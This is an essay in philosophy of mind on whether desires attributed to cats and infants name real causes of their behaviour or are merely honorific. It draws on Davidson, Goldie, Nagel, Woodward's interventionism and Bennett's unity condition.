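# Do Animals and Infants Have the Goals We Attribute to Them? Explanation and After-the-Fact Rationalisation

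## What it means to say that a cat or a baby wants something

Goal attribution is the claim that a creature or system behaves as it does in order to bring about some outcome. People constantly make such claims about one another, and just as readily about pets, babies and sometimes machines. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what the claims mean when their subject cannot speak and may not be able to reason. Some hold that an owner who explains her cat's behaviour by what the cat wants has named a cause of that behaviour. Others suspect that she has only found a sensible way of describing it. The philosopher Peter Goldie calls the word "desire" honorific in such cases, meaning that it is a courtesy title.

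Two cases illustrate the difficulty. A cat sits outside a closed back door. She scratches at it, pauses, scratches again, and walks in when somebody opens it. Her owner says she wants to come in. A ten-month-old baby sits at a table with a cloth in front of her and a toy on its far end, out of reach. She pulls the cloth, the toy slides towards her, and she picks it up. Her father says she wants the toy.

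In *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals*, Kristin Andrews and her co-author describe a cat who meows at the door because she wants someone to let her in, and they observe that people explain animal actions by mental states just as they explain human ones. With babies, psychologists use cloths and towels to study how infants use one object to get another. Willatts (1984), in *The stage-IV infant's solution of problems requiring the use of supports*, found that nine-month-olds chose the right support to obtain a new object, while six-month-olds chose at random. *Means-end problem solving in infancy* (2019) followed 23 infants and dated the emergence of "intentionality" to 6.9 months for pulling a towel and 10.8 months for rotating a turntable to bring an object round. By that measure, a ten-month-old can already pull a cloth on purpose, but this leaves open what "on purpose" implies.

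### Beliefs, desires and practical reasoning

The owner and the father are both using folk psychology, the everyday explanation and prediction of behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states. A belief represents the world as being some way, and is false if the world is not that way. A desire disposes whoever has it to bring something about. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes when a that-clause can give their content, as in "the owner believes that it is raining". "The cat wants to come in" has no that-clause, but it can be rephrased as "the cat desires that she be indoors".

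Suppose an owner says that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, someone who reads minds in the standard sense attributes an attitude, attributes a content to it, and understands how attitudes relate to one another. Here the attitude is wanting and the content is that the cat be indoors. The want is connected to another state that the owner doesn't mention, something like a belief that scratching gets the door open.

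An adult shows the full pattern. A woman has come home without her key, and she rings the bell. Asked why, she answers that she wants to get in and thinks her husband will hear. Her answer fits what philosophers call the belief-desire schema:

> A wants an outcome.
> A believes that doing X will help bring it about.
> So, other things being equal, A does X.

The best-known modern treatment of the schema is "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson used the term "primary reason" for the pair of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. He counted moral principles, lasting tastes and momentary urges as pro attitudes. He remarked that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever believing it would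 be worth doing. Having a pro attitude therefore does not require judging that something is good, which matters for creatures that may make no such judgements.

Practical reasoning is working out what to do from what one wants and what one believes about the means. The woman may have considered the bell, the window and the neighbour's spare key before settling on the bell, or she may have rung without thinking. Davidson thought the schema analysed what it is to have a reason with which one acts. He denied that it reconstructs the agent's reasoning, because real deliberation weighs competing reasons and the schema includes only one. So the schema can fit a person who did not reason on that occasion. It is harder to say whether it can fit a creature that never reasons at all, and Goldie's charge depends on the answer.

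A goal is the outcome a creature acts to bring about, and most behaviour has many other outcomes too. The cat's scratching gets the door open, but it also strips the paint and wakes the dog. Davidson gives the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action under four descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light gives his reason for flipping the switch, but not a reason for alerting the prowler. Anyone who attributes a goal picks out one outcome from the rest in this way. We can ask the man which outcome he wanted, but we can't ask the cat.

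### What kind of state a desire is

Defining desire as a disposition to bring something about is only a start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with Nora, who desires tea. She tends to make herself a cup, finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea seems a good idea. Theorists disagree about which of these effects is essential to desire, and their answers lead to quite different conclusions about the cat and the baby.

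On the simplest theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The cat scratching at the door meets this definition, but the theory also implies that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter, since she is disposed to do so. The usual revision adds belief, so that an organism desires an outcome if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to produce that outcome. Whether the cat has a desire then depends on whether she believes anything about scratching and doors. *Desire* (Pettit, 1998) describes an account of this general type, which identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action and requires no particular feeling.

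Other theorists do explain desire in terms of feeling. If to desire the toy is to be disposed to take pleasure in seeming to have it and displeasure in seeming not to, then whether the baby wants it depends on what she is disposed to take pleasure and displeasure in. Others hold that to desire something is to believe it good, or for it to appear good. Animals are a difficulty for this view, because rats seem to desire to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good. Timothy Schroeder, who draws on the neuroscience of reward, proposes that an organism desires an outcome when it uses representations of that outcome to drive reward-based learning. On his theory, an organism can have desires without language or judgements of value, but it must be able to represent outcomes.

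There is a similar disagreement about what it means to act for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) reports an influential view that anyone who acts for a reason must take something to count in favour of the action. Critics object that animals and young children might act for reasons without having the concepts needed to see their actions as good. We could settle whether a cat acts for reasons by choosing a definition that includes or excludes her, but we would learn nothing about the cat.

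### Predicting behaviour, naming its cause, making sense of it

The owner's sentence can serve several purposes, and she need not have decided which. She may be predicting that the cat will go on scratching until the door opens, then walk through. A neighbour who has only noticed that this cat scratches whenever it is outside at dusk could predict much of this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on folk psychology points out that prediction, attribution and explanation are distinct capacities. We should not assume, then, that every attribution of a mental state explains something. Andrews argues in *Do Apes Read Minds* that attributing propositional attitudes is also neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting behaviour accurately.

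The owner may also mean that some state of the cat, directed at being indoors, helped to cause the scratching. This is a stronger claim than a prediction, since a sign can predict an event without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. The state must also be directed at being indoors, because a movement can have a cause inside the cat without having a goal. For example, a damaged nerve could make her paw jerk against the wood.

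Or she may be making the scratching intelligible to a puzzled guest. According to Davidson, when someone's behaviour strikes us as strange or pointless, learning his reason gives us a new description of what he did, one that fits it into a familiar picture. Davidson called explanations by the agent's own reason "rationalizations", and he didn't mean the word dismissively. In a looser sense, which matters most for animals and infants, to rationalize an action is to show that it makes sense given some aim, whether or not that aim produced it. We can do this without approving of the action. Othello's killing of Desdemona is intelligible given his belief that she has betrayed him, although the belief is false and the killing would be monstrous even if it were true.

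The guest may be satisfied and the prediction may come true even if the bolder claim is false. People can therefore disagree about whether the desires are honorific.

### Having a reason and acting because of it

When Davidson wrote his essay, many of his contemporaries were sure that reasons could not be causes. They thought that giving a reason meant redescribing the action and setting it in its context, and that once the action made sense in that context, nothing was left to explain. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On the contemporaries' view, this explanation did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling.

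Davidson replied that such an account leaves out something essential. A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. For example, a man might want to lose weight and believe that exercise will achieve this, yet exercise at the gym purely for the company. His wish to lose weight would make exercising sensible, but it would not be why he exercised. Davidson asked what has to be added to turn "he exercised and he wanted to lose weight" into "he exercised because he wanted to lose weight". He answered that the reason must be a cause of the action.

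Davidson pressed the point against A. I. Melden, a philosopher who denied that reasons are causes. Melden's example is a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. We understand the action once we see that the man is driving, that a turn is coming up, and that he knows he ought to signal and how to do it. Davidson granted all this but observed that we have learned only that the man had a reason to raise his arm. We still don't know whether he raised it for that reason, because he may have been waving to a friend.

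People can be wrong about which of their own motives made them act. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely name the kinder motive and be wrong about which one moved him. If "because" meant only that the motive fits the deed, he could not be wrong, since both motives fit. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, reads Davidson's main argument as resting on the lack of any real alternative account of this "because". Speaks also notes that Davidson gave only necessary conditions for acting on a reason. They may not be sufficient, because a desire and a belief might cause the right movement in the wrong way.

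The cat and the baby may also want something without acting because they want it. Suppose the cat would rather be indoors. She may still scratch at the door only because closed doors now trigger scratching, after a hundred evenings on which scratching was followed by an open door. The baby may like the toy but pull the cloth because pulling cloths is fun, and then take the toy because it has arrived. Willatts's experiments count against this explanation of the baby's behaviour, because his nine-month-olds ignored the support when the object was not on it. However, a baby who had learned to pull whenever she saw a toy on a cloth would behave in the same way.

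### Attributions made after the fact

People often attribute goals after the behaviour is over. That timing alone cannot make the attributions suspect, because we learn about most causes after their effects. A glazier who finds a stone among the broken glass concludes afterwards that the stone broke the window, and he may well be right.

Davidson noted that what emerges afterwards as *the* reason for an action was often, for the agent at the time, one consideration among several, so explanations given in hindsight can make the deliberation look simpler than it was. A worse fault, which is possible but not inevitable in such explanations, is to revise the goal to suit whatever the agent does. Suppose that when the door opens the cat stays on the step and looks up, and the owner now says that the cat only wanted attention. If the cat had walked in and straight out again, the owner would have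 said that it wanted to inspect the kitchen. An owner who does this has explained none of the cat's behaviour, because no behaviour could have shown the owner to be mistaken. If the owner had said beforehand what the cat would do in each of several circumstances, the cat's behaviour could have counted against the claim. A claim made afterwards can also be tested if there is evidence about the cat that was not used to form it.

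### Whose goals are in question

This report concerns the goals people attribute to animals and infants. Whether animals and infants can themselves attribute goals to others is a separate question. The two questions are easy to confuse in the case of infants because psychologists study both with similar equipment. Sommerville and Woodward (2005), in *Pulling out the intentional structure of action*, examined both how infants pull a cloth to retrieve a toy and how they perceive someone else doing the same. A baby might be able to do either without the other. Much of the research on young children's grasp of desire, including the studies that Steglich-Petersen and Michael review in *Why Desire Reasoning is Developmentally Prior to Belief Reasoning*, is about how children understand other people's wants.

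The question is whether the cat and the baby have a state that counts as a desire and helps cause what they do, or whether talk of their wants only makes their behaviour look sensible to us. It grew out of an older question, whether creatures without language have beliefs, concepts or minds at all. Philosophers have asked that ever since Aristotle defined the human being as the rational animal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*.

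On the most generous view, the cat and the baby have beliefs and desires in the same sense as the woman at the door, and act because of them. Goldie holds that without practical reasoning, "desire" is only a label and does not identify a cause. Davidson himself later denied that creatures without language have thoughts, which implies that the owner's remark is literally false. An intermediate view is that some simpler state, with no content that a that-clause could express, steers the behaviour towards its outcome, and "wants" is a rough name for that state. Some philosophers reply that no hidden state is needed, and that the attribution is true if treating the creature as having the goal reliably predicts what it does. The answer may also vary from one piece of behaviour to the next, so that the same cat scratches to get in on one evening and out of habit on another.

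## Goldie's charge that such attributions are honorific

Peter Goldie was a British philosopher who wrote mainly about emotion, character and narrative. His charge that "desire" is honorific when applied to creatures without practical reasoning most probably belongs with his chapter *There are reasons and reasons* (2007), in a collection that Daniel Hutto and Matthew Ratcliffe edited to challenge the standard picture of folk psychology. In *Folk Psychology Re-Assessed*, a review of the collection, Behme says that the contributors to Goldie's part of the book dispute the central place of beliefs and desires in explaining what people do, and think that character, mood, emotion and upbringing matter too.

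In *Folk psychology without theory or simulation*, the next chapter in the book, Hutto (2007) uses "reasons" for what is central to separate episodes of means-end practical reasoning. On that usage, a creature that does no practical reasoning has no reasons, whatever it wants. Goldie's charge goes further by implying that the creature's wants don't explain its behaviour either.

The following reconstruction of the argument draws on Goldie's charge and his views about emotion, and the premises are not in his words.

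1. The cat does no practical reasoning.
2. A desire helps to produce behaviour only by entering, together with a belief about the means, into practical reasoning.
3. So no desire of the cat's helps to produce her scratching.
4. A desire explains behaviour only if it helps to produce it.
5. So the desire that the owner attributes to the cat explains nothing about the scratching.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject premise 1, 2 or 4. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock would reject at least one of them. *Practical Animal Reasoning* (Niederl, 2021) outlines Glock's view that animals pursue goals guided by their representations of the environment. They therefore act on pairs of beliefs and desires, and they act for reasons. This outline doesn't require an animal to work out what to do, so Glock could accept premise 1 and still reject premise 2.

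Premise 4 is the lesson Davidson drew from people who have a reason for an action but do not act on it. In *Beliefs as inner causes*, Curry (2018) thinks that Davidson's argument is unsound and that there are no objective grounds for supposing that ordinary people treat beliefs as inner causes. Curry prefers Gilbert Ryle's idea that people who attribute a belief are placing the behaviour in a wider pattern of living. If we extend this to desires, the owner may mean only that the cat's scratching at the door belongs with its other efforts to be in the kitchen on cold evenings. She would then not be claiming too much, but it would remain open whether "wants" refers to anything in the cat that causes it to scratch.

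### What "honorific" could mean

If "desire" is only a courtesy title, the cat has no desire. To refute the charge, we would have to show that the cat has a state that meets a definition of desire we also accept for people. The cat already meets the simplest theory's definition, but Schroeder's theory would require evidence that she represents being indoors and that this representation drives her learning.

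Andrews's account of everyday explanation helps show why people would make such honorific attributions. *Telling Stories Without Words* (2009) argues that everyday explanations of behaviour begin with puzzlement or a similar tension and end when the tension is resolved. The explainer has to believe the explanation, but it need not be true. In Andrews's example, we see a man walking erratically down the street, talking to himself, and wonder what is wrong with him. Then we notice the device at his ear and stop wondering. Our explanation is presumably correct, but a false one could have satisfied us equally well.

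"Honorific" could also mean that the desire exists but doesn't explain the behaviour, as it would be if the cat would rather be indoors but scratched only out of habit. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses a thermostat to show how a goal might be left with nothing to explain. We can say that the thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees, but we can say instead that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and explain this without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. We could refute the charge, read this way, by showing that the cat's scratching depends on her desire, so that it would stop or change if the desire did. It would also count against the charge if she scratched, mewed at the window and followed people round to the front door, and these actions had nothing in common except that they tend to get her in.

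On another reading, the complaint is that the attribution fits any behaviour and so cannot be wrong. The owner who decides that her cat "only wanted attention" when it fails to come in is open to this complaint. Bennett gives a more extreme example in *Reading minds in behaviour*. Suppose an animal screams when an eagle appears, and someone says that it wanted to eat the eagle and thought the scream would make the eagle fall dead. The suggestion is absurd, but Bennett wants a principled reason to reject it. If we may adjust the beliefs and desires we attribute to suit each other, we can find a pair that fits anything an animal does.

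Bennett describes two safeguards. We can tie an animal's beliefs to its surroundings, using independent evidence of what it is sensitive to. We can also assume that its desires stay fairly constant, changing only when its condition changes in ways we can know about. An owner who accepts these limits cannot say that her cat wanted warmth on Monday and attention on Tuesday unless something about the cat had changed. By making a prediction, she can refute the charge that her attribution would fit any behaviour. But a correct prediction would not show that the desire caused the behaviour, because habit might have produced it.

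As reconstructed here, Goldie's charge is that the attribution fails to identify a cause. The charge is correct if the cat has no desire to come in, or if she has one but it doesn't cause her scratching. If the attribution would fit whatever the cat did, we have no grounds for accepting it, but she may still be scratching because she wants to come in.

### Nagel on desires that follow from pursuing a goal

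The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had already argued, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), that we ascribe some desires to people merely because they have pursued a goal. He was attacking the view that a desire must prompt every intentional action. Suppose a man who is in no pain books a dental check-up because a neglected tooth might hurt next year. He is acting to avoid that pain, so we can correctly say that he wants to avoid it. Nagel accepted this but denied that it shows what moved the man. The thought of next year's pain may have moved him, and in that case we can ascribe the desire to him only because it did.

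Such an ascription is true, so it is more than a courtesy. It also would not fit everything the man might do, since if he had never picked up the telephone, there would have been no pursuit to base it on. It comes closest to the idea of an idle desire, although Nagel did not need to suppose that the man had a separate state that did nothing.

The comparison gives Goldie less support than it first seems to. Nagel could set the desire aside because the man's recognition of a reason explained the action instead. Goldie's cat recognises no reasons, so if her desire doesn't explain the scratching, something else must, such as a habit. Nagel also allowed that some desires, unlike the dental patient's, come over us without any reasoning. These include the appetites, and a hungry cat's desire for food looks like one of them. So by Nagel's distinction, a reasoning adult's desires are more likely than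 the cat's to add nothing to the explanation.

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Nagel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, reports that Dancy holds that neither the state of desiring something nor the fact that one desires it is ever a motivating reason. If Dancy is right, a woman who rings her own doorbell because she wants to get in does not have that desire as her reason, and neither does the cat. A defender of Goldie could not then say that desires give reasons to people but not to cats.

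### What desires explain when adults act from emotion

Goldie set a demanding standard for desire explanations even for adults, as his part in a dispute about emotional action shows. Rosalind Hursthouse began the dispute in 1991 with a class of actions that she called arational, such as rumpling someone's hair out of love, kicking a door in anger, and rolling around in one's dead wife's clothes out of grief. According to Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, she thought that people do most of these things intentionally, would not do them without the emotion, and want to do them but do not believe that they are a means to anything they value. Since the belief is missing, there is no belief-desire pair and so no reason in Davidson's sense. Hursthouse rejected the suggestions that such people are trying to express their emotion or to get some pleasure.

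Michael Smith replied in 1998 that she had overlooked an obvious pair of belief and desire. The widower desires to roll around in the clothes, and he believes that he can do so by doing what he is doing. Smith admitted that this was "distinctly unsatisfying", because it leaves us wondering why anyone would desire such a thing. He answered that grief disposes people to have such desires. On this view, grief explains where the desire came from, but the belief and desire still make the rolling an action.

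Smith's method works suspiciously well. In *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*, Yip defends the belief-desire account but concedes that it looks ad hoc without some story about how emotions generate desires, since for any action we can attribute a desire to do that very thing. We could say that the cat desires to scratch and believes that by scratching she will scratch. Bennett's safeguards are meant to prevent this fault, which arises here in the explanation of adult behaviour.

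Goldie accepted that a belief and a desire could explain many of Hursthouse's cases, but he denied that the explanation was adequate. His example was Jane, who hates Joan and scratches out the eyes in a photograph of her. Goldie thought the desire to do this to a photograph was "bizarre", and that hatred does not make clear why anyone should have it. But he found it "primitively intelligible" that someone who hates Joan should desire to scratch out Joan's own eyes, meaning that the hatred accounts for this desire and no further explanation is available. On his account, Jane is too civilised to attack Joan, so she only wishes to, which means that she desires it and imagines the desire satisfied. She attacks the photograph instead.

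Scarantino and Nielsen object that Jane could imagine the attack and do nothing, so the wish does not explain why she acts. They also note that Goldie gave up on cases without a symbolic link. He thought the explanation for someone kicking a table was probably just that the person was in the grip of anger.

According to Scarantino and Nielsen, Goldie accepted that a belief and a desire are enough to explain ordinary actions done from emotion, such as jumping over a gate in fear of a bull. Sheredos (2009), in *Motivating Emotional Content*, finds him less satisfied with such explanations in *The Emotions* (2000). In an example from that book, Jim insults Jane, and she hits him. We can say that she wanted to get back at him and believed that hitting him was a way to do it. Goldie objected that this would be equally true if Jane had never been angry, and he thought that acting out of anger is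 a fundamentally different kind of action.

Goldie's honorific charge is easier to understand given his view that correctly attributing a desire to an adult can still leave the action badly explained. He also expected a good explanation to show why the agent would have that desire. However, his theory of emotion allows for states that seem able to make a cat act. Sheredos reports that for Goldie an emotional feeling directed at something in the world, such as fear of a bear, does not require language. If a cat can fear a dog, then by Goldie's standard her desire to get away from it is primitively intelligible, and she has not had to reason her way to it. Goldie could reply that making sense of the desire does not show that it caused the running. He would then need another account of what the fear contributes when the cat runs.

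Scarantino and Nielsen offer such an account, on which an emotion is a tendency to act towards a certain end, such as avoiding something dangerous, and takes priority over whatever else the creature is doing. They describe a man who shoots a vicious dog that has attacked his daughter and goes on shooting long after it is dead. They argue that he would have stopped if a desire to kill the dog had been in control. They group some of the actions Hursthouse discusses with the displacement behaviours that animals show when something thwarts their motives or two motives conflict. If they are right, giving up on belief-desire pairs does not make premise 2 of the argument any safer, because a state directed at an end can produce behaviour without any practical reasoning.

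### The objection from adults who do not deliberate

Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument, because adults often act without reasoning. The woman at the door may have rung the bell without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Smith in which a vain man chooses a shop because it has a mirror, although it never occurs to him that this is his reason. Shaw (2020) observes that many of our desires arise without prior decision or deliberation, yet we often take desires to bear on what it is rational for us to do. If a desire is honorific whenever no reasoning took place, the woman's desire to get in and the vain man's desire to see himself would both be honorific. Goldie could hardly have wanted this result, because he thought that a desire and a belief explained why someone jumps over a gate as a bull approaches, and a person in that situation has seldom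 weighed the alternatives.

Sheredos sums up Davidson's theory as "no primary reasons without deliberative thought", which would make Davidson a precedent for premise 2. But the slogan seems too strict, since Davidson did not offer his schema as a reconstruction of the agent's reasoning. Yip's version of the standard view is less strict, allowing that beliefs and desires may produce action through fairly automatic processes as well as through slow deliberation.

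A defender of Goldie might say that adults always reason, but too fast to notice. That would save premise 2 but weaken premise 1, because if reasoning can be quick, silent and unconscious, we can no longer be sure that the cat doesn't reason.

Appealing to what adults could reason about if asked is more promising. The woman could tell us why she rang, which the cat cannot do, and if we told her that the bell was broken she would knock or telephone. But an ability that someone does not use on a given occasion does not cause what happens then. A driver's ability to read a map does not explain why he turned left if he never looked at one. The woman's answer may also be wrong, as experiments on adults' explanations of their own behaviour suggest. The vain man, for example, might sincerely say that he likes the shop's prices.

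This defence also puts the dividing line in an odd place. Hutto, in *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, argues that children can attribute wants at about two, but can securely explain actions by reasons only after the ages of four and five. If an agent must be able to give her reason, then a three-year-old who drags a chair to the cupboard to get at the biscuits has only an honorific desire for biscuits, but when she does the same thing two or three years later, her desire is a cause. It seems unlikely that learning to explain her action has changed what causes it.

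The defender could reply that the ability to answer is only a sign of something more important, which is that the woman's desire to get in is connected to her beliefs. If she had thought the bell was broken, the same desire would have made her do something else. This connection is a much better reason for calling her desire a cause, and it holds even when she does not stop to think. But unlike the ability to answer, it does not separate people from animals in advance. A cat who finds the door bolted and goes round to an open window also shows some flexibility, though less than the woman's. We would have to test the cat to find out whether this flexibility comes from a desire or from several separate habits.

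Undeliberated actions might instead get their reasons from earlier deliberation. An experienced driver brakes without thinking, but she once had to think about it, and perhaps her reasons then are still her reasons now. This may be true of braking, but it does not explain why she goes to the tap when she is suddenly thirsty, which is the case most like what we attribute to cats and babies.

The charge is more defensible if it concerns only reasons, not causes. Hutto holds that a reason is a belief and a desire with interlocking contents, so attributing a desire alone does not attribute a reason. For example, saying that a man likes yoghurt attributes less to him than saying that he eats it because he wants to be healthy and believes that yoghurt will make him so. Perhaps the cat has nothing with that structure, but her desire could still cause her actions, since many states cause actions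 without being reasons for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who speaks angrily because of stress and lack of sleep. Even the narrower charge is open to dispute, because Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that animals can have reasons of their own without having conceptual abilities.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong, and the general charge fails. Particular attributions may still be honorific. Hutto thinks that when we speculate about why another person acted, we are unlikely to find the right explanation, and that our chances are worst when we most need one. He says the best remedy with people is to ask them. The cat's owner can't ask the cat, and unless she has seen what it does when the door is bolted or the kitchen is cold, she has little basis for saying that it scratched because it wanted to come in.

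## What would make an attributed goal a cause

An owner who has seen her cat scratch at the door once has little evidence that it wants to come in, and seeing the same thing on a thousand more evenings would not add much.

### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree says that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", that is, a power to send people to sleep. Philosophers use the phrase for explanations that merely repeat what they are meant to explain. "She scratches because she wants to come in" has this fault if the owner infers the want from the scratching alone and then uses it to explain the scratching.

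The candidate's answer tells us a little, since it implies that something in the opium sends patients to sleep, rather than the late hour at which they take it. Bennett similarly allows that we can explain why a man called Joe hates Detroit today by saying that he has hated it for years. A settled disposition explains an episode a little. But if "wants to come in" means only "is disposed to scratch at this door", the owner has not attributed a goal, because a disposition to scratch is no more directed at being indoors than at ruining the paint.

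The owner's explanation is not circular if she has evidence of the want other than the scratching. For example, it may have been raining for an hour, and on the last wet evening the cat may have run in as soon as a visitor opened the front door. The attribution should also imply things that the owner has not yet seen. If the cat wants to be indoors, it should walk in when the door opens and stop scratching once inside. If somebody bolts the door and opens the kitchen window, the cat should come in through the window. A mere disposition to scratch implies none of this. According to Bennett, a claim explains a piece of behaviour only if it could have given us grounds to predict that behaviour.

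Even if we have good evidence that the cat wants to be indoors, that desire may not cause her to scratch at the door. She might climb through the window because she wants to be indoors, but scratch at the door out of habit.

### Changing what the cat wants

The philosopher James Woodward worked out a test for causes in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In *Research Interests*, Woodward describes the general idea as clarifying causal claims by associating them with hypothetical experiments. Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, gives Woodward's definition, which in slightly simplified form is:

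> X causes Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability while every variable off the path from X to Y stays fixed.

An intervention, in this sense, must be the only thing responsible for the change in X. It must not affect Y except through X, and it must not be correlated with any other cause of Y. Eronen's example is a trial of penicillin for a staphylococcal infection. If the nurses who give the drug also clean the patients' wounds, a higher recovery rate does not show that the penicillin worked. An intervention doesn't have to be deliberate, since any suitably independent causal process will do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Minds are not part of the definition, so it applies equally to drugs, thermostats and software.

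For the cat, X is how much she wants to be in the kitchen and Y is how much she scratches. The owner has to hold constant the closed door, the light and sounds on the step, and the cat's history of evenings when scratching opened the door.

The owner then needs a way to change the want and nothing else. She could give the cat a huge meal in the garden, but a full cat may be sleepy and scratch less for that reason alone. She could have a dog waiting when the door opens, but the cat would then learn that scratching leads to a dog, which would change her training too. It would be better to carry the cat into the kitchen through the front door one afternoon while a neighbour's noisy dog is there, carry her out again, and send the dog home. The cat has now had a bad time in the kitchen without having scratched at anything, and at dusk the back door looks, smells and sounds as it always has. On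 other days the owner carries her through the same rooms with no dog in them, in case the carrying alone upsets her.

Suppose the cat scratches at the door less on the evenings after she has met the dog. The owner should count only the scratching before the door opens, because what happens afterwards may teach the cat something new. The owner should also check that the cat still climbs the fence and stalks birds as usual, since a generally frightened cat would do less of everything. If the cat has cut back only on trying to get in, the scratching depended on how attractive she found the kitchen.

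If the cat scratches as much as ever, perhaps she did not mind the dog, which the owner can check by opening the door. If she scratches hard and then refuses to go in, she no longer wants to be in the kitchen and is probably scratching out of habit. But this would not prove that her desire never contributes on ordinary evenings. Habit may keep the scratching going once the desire has gone, just as a door pushed by two people will still open when one of them stops, if either could open it alone. Psychologists run a controlled version of this test, called outcome devaluation. They make a reward unattractive and then check whether the animal still works for it when none is delivered.

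Researchers can test beliefs in the same way. Eronen describes experiments in which people watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat and later receive misleading information that the hat was red. When asked about the event, they tend to say the hat was red. The misinformation changed their belief, which changed what they said. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, holds that scientific psychology explains behaviour this way, by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered the person's psychological states.

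Some critics object that Woodward's definition is circular, because it explains causes in terms of interventions, which are a kind of cause. Eronen replies that we should judge the account by its usefulness. The circularity is harmless in the cat's case, because the owner can know what she needs to know, that frightening a cat in a room makes it less keen on the room, without knowing whether keenness causes scratching.

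### Doing something because of what it brings about

"She scratches in order to get in" can seem to explain the scratching by an event that has not happened yet, and that won't happen if nobody is at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists backwards causation among the standing complaints against explaining things by goals. Another is that such explanations attribute the action of a mind where there is none. In a book of 1976, the philosopher Larry Wright offered an analysis that seems to need neither backwards causation nor a mind. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, quotes his formula, which amounts to this:

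> S does B for the sake of G if and only if
> (i) B tends to bring about G, and
> (ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A tendency already exists when the behaviour begins, so it can cause that behaviour. The cat can scratch because scratching tends to get the door opened, even on an evening when nobody is home to open it.

Natural selection can make Wright's formula true of a creature that wants nothing. If someone blows on a newborn baby's eye, the baby blinks. Blinking tends to protect the eyes, and babies blink because it has this effect, since ancestors who blinked were more likely to keep their sight and have descendants. By the formula, the baby blinks for the sake of her eyes, but she need not have any desire about them.

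Past reward can do the same within a single life. Even if the cat scratches purely from habit, scratching tends to get her in, and she does it because it has worked before, whether or not she wants to come in tonight. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* argues that some behaviour learned through reward counts as goal-directed on Wright's analysis, but notes that our ordinary idea of goal-directedness seems closely tied to belief and desire. So the owner may be right that the cat scratches in order to get in, in Wright's sense, but wrong that she scratches because she wants to get in.

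We can tell the two claims apart by asking which intervention would change the scratching. If the cat scratches from habit, putting a frightening dog in the kitchen would not change this evening's scratching. A different past would have changed it, because she would never have begun if nobody had opened the door. Goldie would then be right that the word "desire" names no cause of the cat's scratching, but being let in on earlier evenings would still have helped to cause it.

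Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, denies that intentional human action has the structure that Wright describes. If a woman without her key rings a bell that broke last week, she rings it to get in, even though ringing a broken bell does not tend to get anyone in. Her false belief about the bell explains her behaviour. Similarly, a cat that paws at a bird on a television screen seems to be trying to catch it, though pawing at a screen does not tend to catch birds. Wright's formula thus seems to include some behaviour that involves no desire and to leave out some that does.

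### One goal and many mechanisms

Bennett's requirement for a goal is stricter than Wright's. He rejects as false the story that his thermostat closes its switch because it wants the room warmer and thinks that closing the switch will make it so. The story adds nothing, because the rule about the temperatures at which the switch closes and opens already covers every case to which the story applies. Bennett still thinks philosophers can learn something from telling it.

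From the example he draws a general condition, which he calls the unity condition. A creature has a goal only if a single account in terms of that goal covers some class of its behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. By a mechanistic generalisation he means a rule that links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement. When a chameleon flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, we may say that it wants the fly. If we then learned that a simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's direction accounted for every catch, most of us would feel that the link fully explained the behaviour.

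An animal that hunts rabbits runs, dodges, climbs, digs, swims and keeps still, and it responds to many kinds of sight, smell and sound. These movements use different muscles, and the clues may have no sensory quality in common. The occasions are alike in that each gives the animal evidence that something it could do would get it food. We can therefore predict that it will go after the next rabbit, even if we can't predict how. Each movement still has its own physiological explanation, which may go deeper, but a list of those explanations would not show what the movements have in common. Bennett treats this variety as a matter of degree, so he considers a goal explanation of behaviour that involves a handful of mechanisms "permissible but not very good".

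A cat who scratches at the back door, mews at the window and follows people round to the front seems to do well by this standard. But occasions that look varied to its owner may all include something the cat notices, such as the sound of a tin opener. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, explains how to look for such a trigger, using the example of an animal that gives a certain call whenever a dark patch appears in a clear sky. We should first present the patch in many different circumstances. If the animal also calls in response to dozens of other stimuli, we should look for a subtle smell or sound they share. We have evidence that the animal calls because it thinks a predator is near only if we find no such shared feature.

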